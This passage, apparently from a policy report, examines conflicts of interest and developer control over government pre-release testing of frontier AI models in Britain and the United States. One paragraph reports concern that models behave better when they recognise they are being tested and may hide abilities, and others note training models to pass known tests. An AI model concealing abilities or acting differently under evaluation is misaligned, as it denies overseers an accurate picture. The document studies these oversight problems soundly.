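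He was to stay until 6 November on stricter terms. The August safeguards had satisfied the department in private, but they were replaced less than a week after becoming public. Under the new terms, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic before he left, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these terms but also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the handling of conflicts. He did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

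Better recusal rules at ARIA would not have answered every objection. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now compete against a lobbyist "who was meant to be their champion". Anthropic gained Clifford's knowledge of the British government and his contacts in it, and he could use both no matter how fairly he had behaved in office.

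### Staff on loan

Outside organisations have also lent staff to the British department that housed UK AISI until the government abolished it in 2026. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology, founded by Oracle's Larry Ellison, sent senior staff, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. Faculty placed one employee there. The Blair institute also hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to the same job. Rules limit how former officials can lobby their old colleagues, but this person was working alongside those colleagues again while employed by the institute.

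A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, also worked in the department on secondment. Computer Weekly reported that the department later tried to recruit about 25 more people for year-long secondments.

None of the organisations named so far as lending staff is a frontier developer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has seconded staff to UK AISI or to the American centre. When an MP asked about the government's ties to these companies in March 2026, the minister described memoranda of understanding, joint projects and shared research (Hansard). Neither body publishes a full list of its staff and who pays them, so an unreported secondment is possible. But everyone known to have moved between a developer and government left one before joining the other.

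### The American appointments

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and left in 2021 to found a nonprofit. His duties at the institute included designing and running tests of frontier models for national security risks, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano*, which lists him as a federal employee. He would help evaluate his former employer's products, but he had left OpenAI three years earlier, well beyond the one-year limit.

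The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. She oversaw the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test models before release, and she left in February 2025, as reported by Insurance Journal (2025). She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. The move alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because her institute made agreements with both companies and obtained access that the government wanted.

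Collin Burns moved from industry to government in April 2026, after the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI and, from December 2024, on Anthropic's technical staff. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and that nobody had told some senior White House figures of his selection in advance. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk).

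*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. The two accounts disagree about whether he had begun the job, but neither mentions a breach of any conflict rule.

Burns had a real conflict of interest, because CAISI was assessing Anthropic's Mythos at the time and under the one-year rule he would normally have needed permission to take part. A director who must step aside from work on one of the most important models on the market is at a serious disadvantage. But Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the post, which removed his most obvious financial interest. The administration could have granted permission or handed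 the Anthropic work to a deputy. Removing him looks more like a consequence of the administration's quarrel with the company than an attempt to protect the tests from bias.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent his career in government science and at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST only weeks before, took over as acting director while keeping his main job. CAISI had three heads in about three months. Fall and Raman had no known ties to a frontier developer, but neither had built a frontier model, and three months gave Fall little time to learn what the companies know.

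### Evidence from securities, patents and banking

A handful of careers can't show whether moving between government and industry biases decisions. Economists have studied the question in fields with far more cases and reached different conclusions.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examines 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Some later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission. The researchers tested whether these lawyers had been lenient in order to please such firms. On the whole, they had been tougher than their colleagues, judging by how much of the investors' losses the commission recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the chief executive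 was among the defendants. However, there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved over a tenth more patents for firms that later hired them than would otherwise be expected. The examiners were also generous to other firms that might have offered them a job. Patents granted to future employers received fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. The leniency shrank or vanished where examiners had little prospect of being hired, so firms were probably not just recruiting people who were lenient by nature.

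Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large collection of public CVs to follow American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more people moved in both directions between regulatory agencies and the industry when enforcement was heavy. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, regulators should have left for the industry mostly when enforcement was light. The economists suggested that strict and complicated rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks, which gives officials a reason to favour complexity. They also found that regulators left in greater numbers during booms, and that the better educated had become especially hard to keep.

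The results differ largely because the three jobs offer different ways to impress a future employer. A securities lawyer shows skill by winning cases, and the law firm that later hires the lawyer was not the defendant. A patent examiner can do a firm a direct favour by approving its application, and few outsiders ever read the thousands of decisions that examiners make. The banking study measured staff movements, not the treatment of particular banks, so it could have missed favours like those patent examiners gave.

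Testers of AI models have reasons to be tough, as the lawyers do, and reasons to be lenient, as the patent examiners do. Testers who break a model's safeguards show a skill that developers pay for. But their future employer is often the company whose model they are testing, and there are only a few such companies. Leniency is most likely in choices that outsiders can't see, such as how long to keep looking for a fault or how strongly to word a private warning. If testers behave like bank regulators, the current AI boom also makes them likely to leave quickly.

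### Hiring from industry or restricting it

Crawford and Sobel's model can illustrate the case for hiring former developer staff. Suppose the developer has a bias of 0.20, so that letting it decide causes the public an average loss of 0.040. If the decision goes instead to a former employee who keeps half that bias and whose estimates have a typical error of 0.10, the average loss is 0.10² + 0.10², or 0.020. An unbiased outsider would do better only with a typical error below about 0.14. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an official's skill can outweigh some remaining sympathy for an old employer.

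But if the recruit kept the full bias of 0.20, the loss would be at least 0.040, and the government would do no better than if it had let the developer decide. Biased officials also tend to err in the same direction, so a body that hires all its leaders from the same few companies can't expect their errors to cancel out. Such a body may also struggle to persuade the public that it is impartial, even when its decisions are sound.

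Restrictions also have drawbacks. Recusal suits an adviser with shares in one small company among hundreds, but it works less well at a testing body, where a chief technology officer who stepped aside from everything concerning OpenAI would miss a large part of the institute's work. A long ban on returning to industry would put off researchers whose skills go out of date quickly and who already accept far lower pay in government. Excluding people because of a former employer, as apparently happened to Burns, loses their expertise even if they no longer have any interest in the company.

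Narrower rules deal with most of the danger with fewer drawbacks. Hogarth's fixed sale price removed a financial motive and let him keep his post. Governments can let a company's former employees help design the tests for its model but leave the final decision to someone who never worked there. They can also bar departing officials from lobbying old colleagues for a year or two but let them return to technical research.

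In the patent study, the examiners did their favours before they changed jobs. A ban on lobbying afterwards makes an official less valuable to a company, but it does not help a supervisor identify officials whose judgement may already be affected. To close that gap, officials would have to report job talks when they begin and immediately hand over any work on the company. McDonald told Parliament when his department learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, but not when Clifford and the company had started talking.

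## Testing unreleased models on the developer's terms

Even a government tester with no ties to any company has to get access to an unreleased model from the company that built it. Pre-release testing lets officials gather their own evidence, but in Britain and the United States developers have largely set the conditions.

A developer might plan to release a model on Monday 30 March and promise to let a government body test it first. The testers would want to know whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards would prevent that.

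### The agreement and the model version

Government bodies and developers usually have a general agreement before they discuss any particular model. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. Its successor, CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Developers have also promised outside testing in summit pledges, though whether Google kept its promise has been disputed.

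Each company decides whether to sign, so a developer that doesn't can release a model that no official has examined. According to the AI Security Institute's 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute looks for models likely to match or beat the best available, judging partly by the computing power used to train them. For an unreleased model, the developer holds that figure. But the institute chooses which dangers to test for, and it considers this freedom one reason to trust an outside test more than a company's own.

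The developer chooses which version of the model to lend. A frontier model exists as snapshots saved during training, as a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, and as a finished product with filters that screen questions and answers. Testers need the helpful-only version to find out what the model knows about biological weapons, and the finished product to find out whether the safeguards work. If they have only the finished product, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. CAISI's partners supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder.

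The model may also change after the testers receive it. If they get it on 2 March, the developer has four more weeks to train it and adjust its filters, which could add a new ability or open a gap in the safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the released model may be too different from the tested one for the results to apply. Starting earlier gives testers more time but makes this problem worse. The developer could let them quickly repeat the main tests on the final version, though this might delay the release. Otherwise, the testers have to rely on the developer's assurance that nothing important has changed.

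### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: how deeply testers can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They describe three depths. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets them train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and change all of its internal workings as it runs. The researchers combine depth, information and time into three access levels (AL):

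| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with versions that lack refusal training or filters | Topics included in and left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
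| AL2 | Grey-box | Also tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | Models with much greater abilities than earlier ones |
| AL3 | White-box | Also the composition of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 working days | The largest advances, or cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

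Shallow access makes a dangerous ability easier to miss, partly because rare answers may not appear during testing. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who ask 1,000 times still have a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing one. To reduce the chance to 5%, they would have to ask about 3,000 times, and repeat this for every other question on their list. After the release, a million attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 usable answers. Testers with grey-box access can instead take a known dangerous answer, read the probability the model gives to each word, and multiply these to estimate how likely the whole answer is. This works best when the answer can take only a few forms, such as a name or a number.

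A model may also have an ability that it doesn't show in ordinary conversation. A little extra training on suitable examples can bring it out, so testers who can train the model get a better estimate of the worst it could do. White-box methods go further, and have uncovered harmful behaviour that testers missed when they only questioned the model. But this evidence comes from models that anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a leading company's closed model, so its value there is likely but unproven.

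Limited access tends to push results in the developer's favour because it weakens testers' methods, and weaker methods more often miss dangerous things a model can do. Testers can confirm that a model is able to do something dangerous by seeing it happen, but they can't rule it out just because their methods failed to produce it. Hurried testers can also raise false alarms, but a developer with a release date will usually look for those and point them out.

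Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester can use a model's word probabilities to work out some of its design, and a helpful-only version could help a malicious tester plan a cyberattack. Staff who examine several companies' models might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each tester can access, and that they could provide AL2 access today. They based the levels on public information, so some private arrangements may already give testers deeper access. The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to restrict government testers, who can hold security clearances, than to restrict private auditors.

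Even full access may not be enough if a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, raised this concern about the low rate of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that more disclosure cannot fix this problem, because oversight requires an overseer who can judge the system independently. Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful, since testers who can see inside a model may be able to detect when it is hiding an ability. Rost's broader comparison of six kinds of AI oversight, including UK AISI's testing, relies on one analyst's ratings, so it can't settle the disagreement. The problem is worst for testers with shallow access, who see only the good behaviour and can't find out what produced it.

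### Engineering help and time

Testers also need help from the developer's engineers, who know which tools and settings bring out the model's best performance. The company decides how much time its engineers give them. Because a model's score depends so much on these tools and settings, a developer can make a dangerous model look harmless by answering the testers' questions slowly or incompletely.

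Close cooperation has the opposite risk. Company engineers who help set up a test learn what it contains, and they could then train the next model to pass it without making the model safer. AI Security Institute staff use one set of tasks to find the best set-up for a model and a separate set to measure its ability. This prevents them from overestimating the model, and would also let them discuss the first set with the company's engineers while keeping the second to themselves.

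The developer can help testers interpret their results by telling them what its own tests found. For example, OpenAI assured METR, another private evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This may well be true, but an evaluator can check it only by seeing the internal reports, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3.

Time determines which tests are possible at all. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing:

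- Light tests run automatically and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. They cover many dangers but not very accurately.
- Standard tests add manual work and some probing by experts, and take one to two weeks. The institute uses them when the light tests show a worrying increase in ability.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. They involve full expert attacks on the model and sometimes experiments that compare people working with the model to people working without it.

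If the testers in the example receive the model on 2 March, they have 20 working days. That is the minimum for most tests under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it leaves time for light tests, standard tests and perhaps the start of an elevated one. If they receive it on 23 March, they have five working days. A light test might find something alarming on Friday afternoon, but the standard test that should follow would take until at least the next Friday, after the release on Monday. The developer would have to postpone the launch because of an uncertain result or go ahead without resolving it.

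Real tests have been closer to the second case. Charnock and colleagues found that UK AISI and Apollo had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4. Extra information does little to make up for the short period, because testers have no time to read it. Better tools might make tests faster, but some of the work, such as experiments with human volunteers, is hard to speed up.

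### The developer's review and the public report

The testers give the developer their findings. They do not declare the model safe, because the AI Security Institute considers the science too young for that. The arrangement has no legal force, so the developer decides whether the findings justify a delay, a repair or no change. The developer can also dispute the findings, and it may be right, since it knows the model better than the testers do.

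A developer has good reasons to ask for cuts to a test report before it is published. A detailed report could reveal trade secrets or teach readers how to get around the model's safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues recommend redactions and non-disclosure agreements for such material. But the same agreement could let a company suppress a merely embarrassing result, and readers of a shortened report can't tell why a passage is missing. Testers are better protected if the agreement lists the permitted reasons for a cut before anyone knows the results.

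For many models, the public learns about a government test mainly from the system card, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. The public knows how short a time UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic reported it in the system card. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, but a developer that writes the main account of a test of its own model can also decide what to leave out.

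### Joint work on safeguards in 2025

UK AISI and CAISI's joint projects with OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that testing on a developer's terms can work. The lawyer Tom Whittaker summarised them in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The companies provided models, documents, internal tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI also gave UK AISI helpful-only versions of its models and the written reasoning of the system that monitors its models for misuse.

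UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and the company changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both bodies also tested several versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude models and found enough ways through that Anthropic changed the filters' design. Whittaker reported that deep access and sustained contact helped testers find subtler faults and companies repair them faster.

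The officials learned things here that they could not have learned from a company's own report, and the companies acted on the findings. But cooperation is easiest in cases like this. Developers want strong safeguards, since a public failure would hurt them, and most of these faults had an engineering solution. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the developer's bias was small. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would strain the relationship much more. The details also come largely from announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had more reason to describe the faults they had fixed than any they hadn't.

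CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder. Others were on models already on the market, so the number of pre-release tests is smaller. The total shows that CAISI had become an experienced tester, but not how often its results changed a developer's plans.

### The American government steps in

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early access to frontier models. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described the two main tasks it gave agencies 60 days to complete. The first was to design a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough to be covered, based on their skill at cyberattack and defence. The second was to write a voluntary framework for developers to give the government and selected "trusted partners" secure access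 up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licence or other approval requirement. The Treasury and the departments responsible for defence and homeland security lead the classified process, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is consulted.

A developer would give the American government at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, whereas the EU's code normally expects at least 20 working days.

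Ten days after the order, the government showed it could also act without a developer's consent. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer because complying would be difficult. The dispute was about a possible way round the model's safeguards and how serious it was. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

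At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the users one by one, as 高 reported. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

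The government still consulted the companies on the rules. In July it was negotiating release standards with them, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had read it or when it would take effect, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Three days later, representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it at the White House. Officials told them that the tests would not apply for now to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exception is odd because nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed one, as Anthropic did.

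CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. A coalition from the left and the right asked for its publication, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to bigger companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In November the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement between the two sides in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Keeping the tests themselves secret has an obvious justification, since developers could train models to stay just below a known threshold. But the large developers have seen the framework, so the secrecy keeps it mainly from their smaller competitors and the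 public.

### The NSA and the end of public reports

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has taken a key role in the voluntary testing programme. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has its own hacking specialists, who can judge a model's hacking skill without asking the developer to explain it.

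In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. ABC News reported that by November the centre, now called CAISSI, was still not publishing its research.

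The White House also became more involved in the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

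No public evidence shows that developers asked for the halt to publication. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and the reported reason for the halt was national security. Without evidence of industry influence, the halt can't be called regulatory capture. But it leaves the public more dependent on the companies, because a system card is harder to challenge without an official report to compare it with. It also hides any findings that a developer would have preferred to keep quiet, which would be the best evidence of the centre's independence.

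### Whether power over release makes officials less dependent

The threat of a forced withdrawal clearly helps officials obtain a model. A developer that might suddenly lose its customers has a strong reason to offer early access, and RUSI points out that good relations with the government can also bring valuable contracts. It is much less clear that the threat helps officials understand the model. After the government took two models off the market in June, the White House and Anthropic began working together on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is, according to RUSI. The government needed the company's help to work out what kind of flaw would justify a withdrawal.

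A power to block releases is risky without knowledge, and its effect resembles that of the ceiling in Crawford and Sobel's model. With a developer bias of 0.20, the best ceiling, 0.80, cuts the public's average loss from 0.040 to 0.029, even though officials have learned nothing new about the particular AI model. But a ceiling of 0.50 blocks so many safe releases that the loss rises to 0.056, and any ceiling below 0.60 is worse than none. Officials can gain from a rough limit, provided they have a fair idea of how biased developers are and how dangerous AI models tend to be.

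A government body's power over developers can also make them less open. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. A published law sets out the office's powers to demand information and test models, so a company can at least predict what might follow from a bad result. An American developer faces a secret threshold and has seen two of Anthropic's models become unavailable within days of a launch. Its engineers may hesitate to tell testers about a weakness, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers could do more safely in 2025. Anthropic nevertheless reportedly supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, and five Democratic senators asked the White House to replace its changing instructions with public rules.

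Legal power over developers therefore helps more with some dangers than with others. For cyberattacks, the government can combine compulsory access with the NSA's own expertise, and it may need little from the developer beyond the model and a working set-up. If the danger is that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, much of the relevant evidence is in the training records and the model's internal workings. An order to withdraw the model would not give officials access to either, and few people outside the companies have experience interpreting them.

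## Consortia, benchmarks and standards made with companies

To test a model, officials need to know what to measure, how to measure it and which results should cause alarm. A small public body can rarely work all this out alone, so the US AI Safety Institute and its successors developed many of their methods with outside organisations, of which companies were the largest group.

### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

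NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 to develop measurements and guidelines for AI. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), opened it to any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Applicants described their contribution in a letter, and NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. More than 600 letters arrived in 75 days, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and the consortium grew from about 200 members in February 2024 to more than 280.

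Most members had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but by law it can't pay the partner. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions, and the laboratory can keep commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years. A CRADA gives an agency with little money a cheap way to get skilled help. But it favours partners that can afford to work unpaid, which is easier for a large company than for a civil rights group.

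The initial membership list (NIST, 2024) has about 225 names. Slightly more than half are companies, and another dozen or so are trade associations and similar industry bodies. About a sixth are universities. Roughly a quarter are nonprofits, think tanks, professional societies and hospitals, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. These shares are approximate because some names fit more than one group.

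Most of the companies don't build frontier models. The list includes banks, consultancies, an oil company and a seed producer, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are a small minority. Four of those five had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that was itself a member. The number of members of each kind is a poor measure of influence, because a developer can teach NIST far more than a seed producer can about testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge.

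The founding notice listed nine areas of work, including guidelines for developers, tests for dangerous abilities, places to run such tests, and methods of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). At their first in-person meeting, in December 2024, members presented projects that included a template for companies to report voluntarily on how they manage risks. The head of NIST praised members for "selflessly" working together, though the companies among them had an interest in the guidelines, which would apply to their own products.

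### The consortium in 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and announced six task groups. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, so much of the work had presumably stopped. The new aims include promoting the use of American AI as well as measuring it.

One task group is restarting earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on faults such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive data. Three others work on evaluation methods, labelling data for risk assessment, and templates for documenting AI systems. The sixth writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will submit to standards bodies led by the private sector. A company can therefore help write a standard in the consortium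 and then help revise it in the body that adopts it.

In 2023 NIST asked for consortium members with expertise in subjects including AI safety, fairness and red-teaming. By October 2026 it had dropped those three subjects and added security vulnerabilities as a new one. The founding notice also promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The current invitation omits those words and offers members the complete list of activities.

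Members now have less freedom to describe the consortium in public. The amended agreement allows them one approved statement about it, and NIST wants to approve any outside article before publication. The rule stops companies from using their membership to advertise, and the approved statement says NIST does not endorse products. But a civil rights group that thought developers were dominating its task group would also have to ask NIST before saying so. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a broad membership leads to balanced work.

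### How a misuse guideline changed after comments

Influence is easier to see in public drafts. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidelines for preventing people from using powerful models to cause harm. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute released a second draft in January 2025. Nearly two years later, that draft still appears to be the latest version.

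In its letter, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked for the guidelines to explicitly adopt "marginal risk", which means judging a model by the danger it adds to what is already possible. It asked the institute to explain what kind of expertise developers should seek, giving biologists with laboratory experience as an example. It also wanted a stronger warning that publishing details of tests could help attackers or let the answers leak into training data. Finally, it asked for a clear distinction between a model and the finished system around it, which may have extra safeguards.

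The second draft fully met the first of these requests and largely met the last. It says the guidelines apply to marginal risk and suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a product. On disclosure, the institute added that developers might share sensitive details only with national security authorities, but it still asked them to describe each test in enough detail for others to repeat it. The main list of practices doesn't define the expertise developers need.

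Other changes in the second draft eased the demands on developers:

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Set and document a threshold for each kind of misuse | Plan safeguards to match the model's expected abilities, and consider the organisation's own "risk tolerances" |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Treat independence as one of several factors in choosing a team |
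| A release whose risk is not under control | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |

The Forum asked for none of these three changes in its letter, and NIST doesn't mention them in its list of key updates. Another commenter may have proposed them, or the institute's staff may have decided on them alone. The changes served developers' interests, but that doesn't prove that developers caused them. The institute also made the second draft more demanding in places, telling developers to test a model during training as well as afterwards, and to publish the results of tests done after release.

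Several very different groups could also claim success. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, had asked for a marginal-risk framework and guidance for the whole supply chain, and the second draft has both. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its comments on the first draft, IAPS, a think tank, had proposed arranging the objectives by stage of a model's life, and the second draft includes a diagram that does roughly this.

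Critics of the industry did not obviously lose out in the second draft. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), by an advocacy group, welcomed several changes that matched the group's earlier advice, and CDT (2025), a civil liberties group and consortium member, called the new text "a marked improvement". MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had pointed to the need for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The second draft still expressly leaves out accidents.

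The emphasis on marginal risk may be the change that matters most for later tests. It is reasonable, because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. But the measured risk depends on the baseline, and under the second draft, developers are to count existing models among the tools attackers already have. Suppose an amateur has a 2% chance of making a certain weapon with a search engine alone, and each of five successive models adds one percentage point. Each developer could truthfully report that its model added only one point, even though the five models together had raised the chance to 7%. The first draft had the same weakness. The Forum's example instead uses online search as the baseline, which would reveal the whole increase.

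### DualChem, a benchmark built by a supplier

A benchmark is a standardised test that lets officials compare models. In February 2025 the institute announced a CRADA with Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests for AI developers and also works for governments. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, came out twenty months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the idea for the partnership came from the company's early contact with the institute. Scale asked which areas of national security mattered most, and the government chose chemistry.

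DualChem has 600 questions about subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas these questions could come from an honest chemist or from someone making a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

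On a 600-question test, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The gap between the best models and the typical one is therefore real, but small differences in rank mean little. The scores also don't show how dangerous a model is. A score of 67% would be worrying if professional chemists got 60%, but less so if they got 95%. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study "uplift", the help a novice gets from a model. Researchers would need an experiment with human volunteers to measure this directly.

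The more useful finding, on safeguards, was that models answered most questions even when they had classified them as possibly dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. This result is unwelcome to developers in general, so having customers in the industry evidently does not prevent a company from producing such findings. The public learned of it from Scale because CAISSI's public reports on leading models had stopped in June.

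Officials also gained a test that no model had been trained on. Developers train models on huge collections of text that often include published tests, so a model can score well because it has already learned the answers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had kept DualChem's data private for this reason.

The secrecy depends on the people who know the questions, and Scale has business ties to the companies whose models it tests. In June 2025, four months after the CRADA was announced, Meta bought 49% of Scale for a reported $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its work on advanced AI. Nothing suggests that Scale has passed questions to Meta or anyone else. But even without leaking questions, staff who know what the test covers could prepare training data on the same topics, which would raise a developer's score without any visible breach.

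CAISI could reduce this danger by writing some of the questions itself and keeping them from Scale. A large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would then be a warning. The centre has some of the necessary skills, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists checking benchmarks' statistical validity among CAISI's projects. In July, NIST also opened its own testing service, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

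Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many questions in biology tests no longer show what new models can do that older ones couldn't. Recent gains came mostly on the difficult questions. DualChem's best score leaves room for improvement, but a government that relies on such tests will need new ones regularly. Fenkell said that Scale could build them for any field officials care about, and that the government must interpret the results and decide policy. If Scale did so, officials would have more tests, but the skill of making them would stay with the company.

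### Measuring a model by how well it predicts text

A measure can favour some companies even when everyone calculates it honestly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

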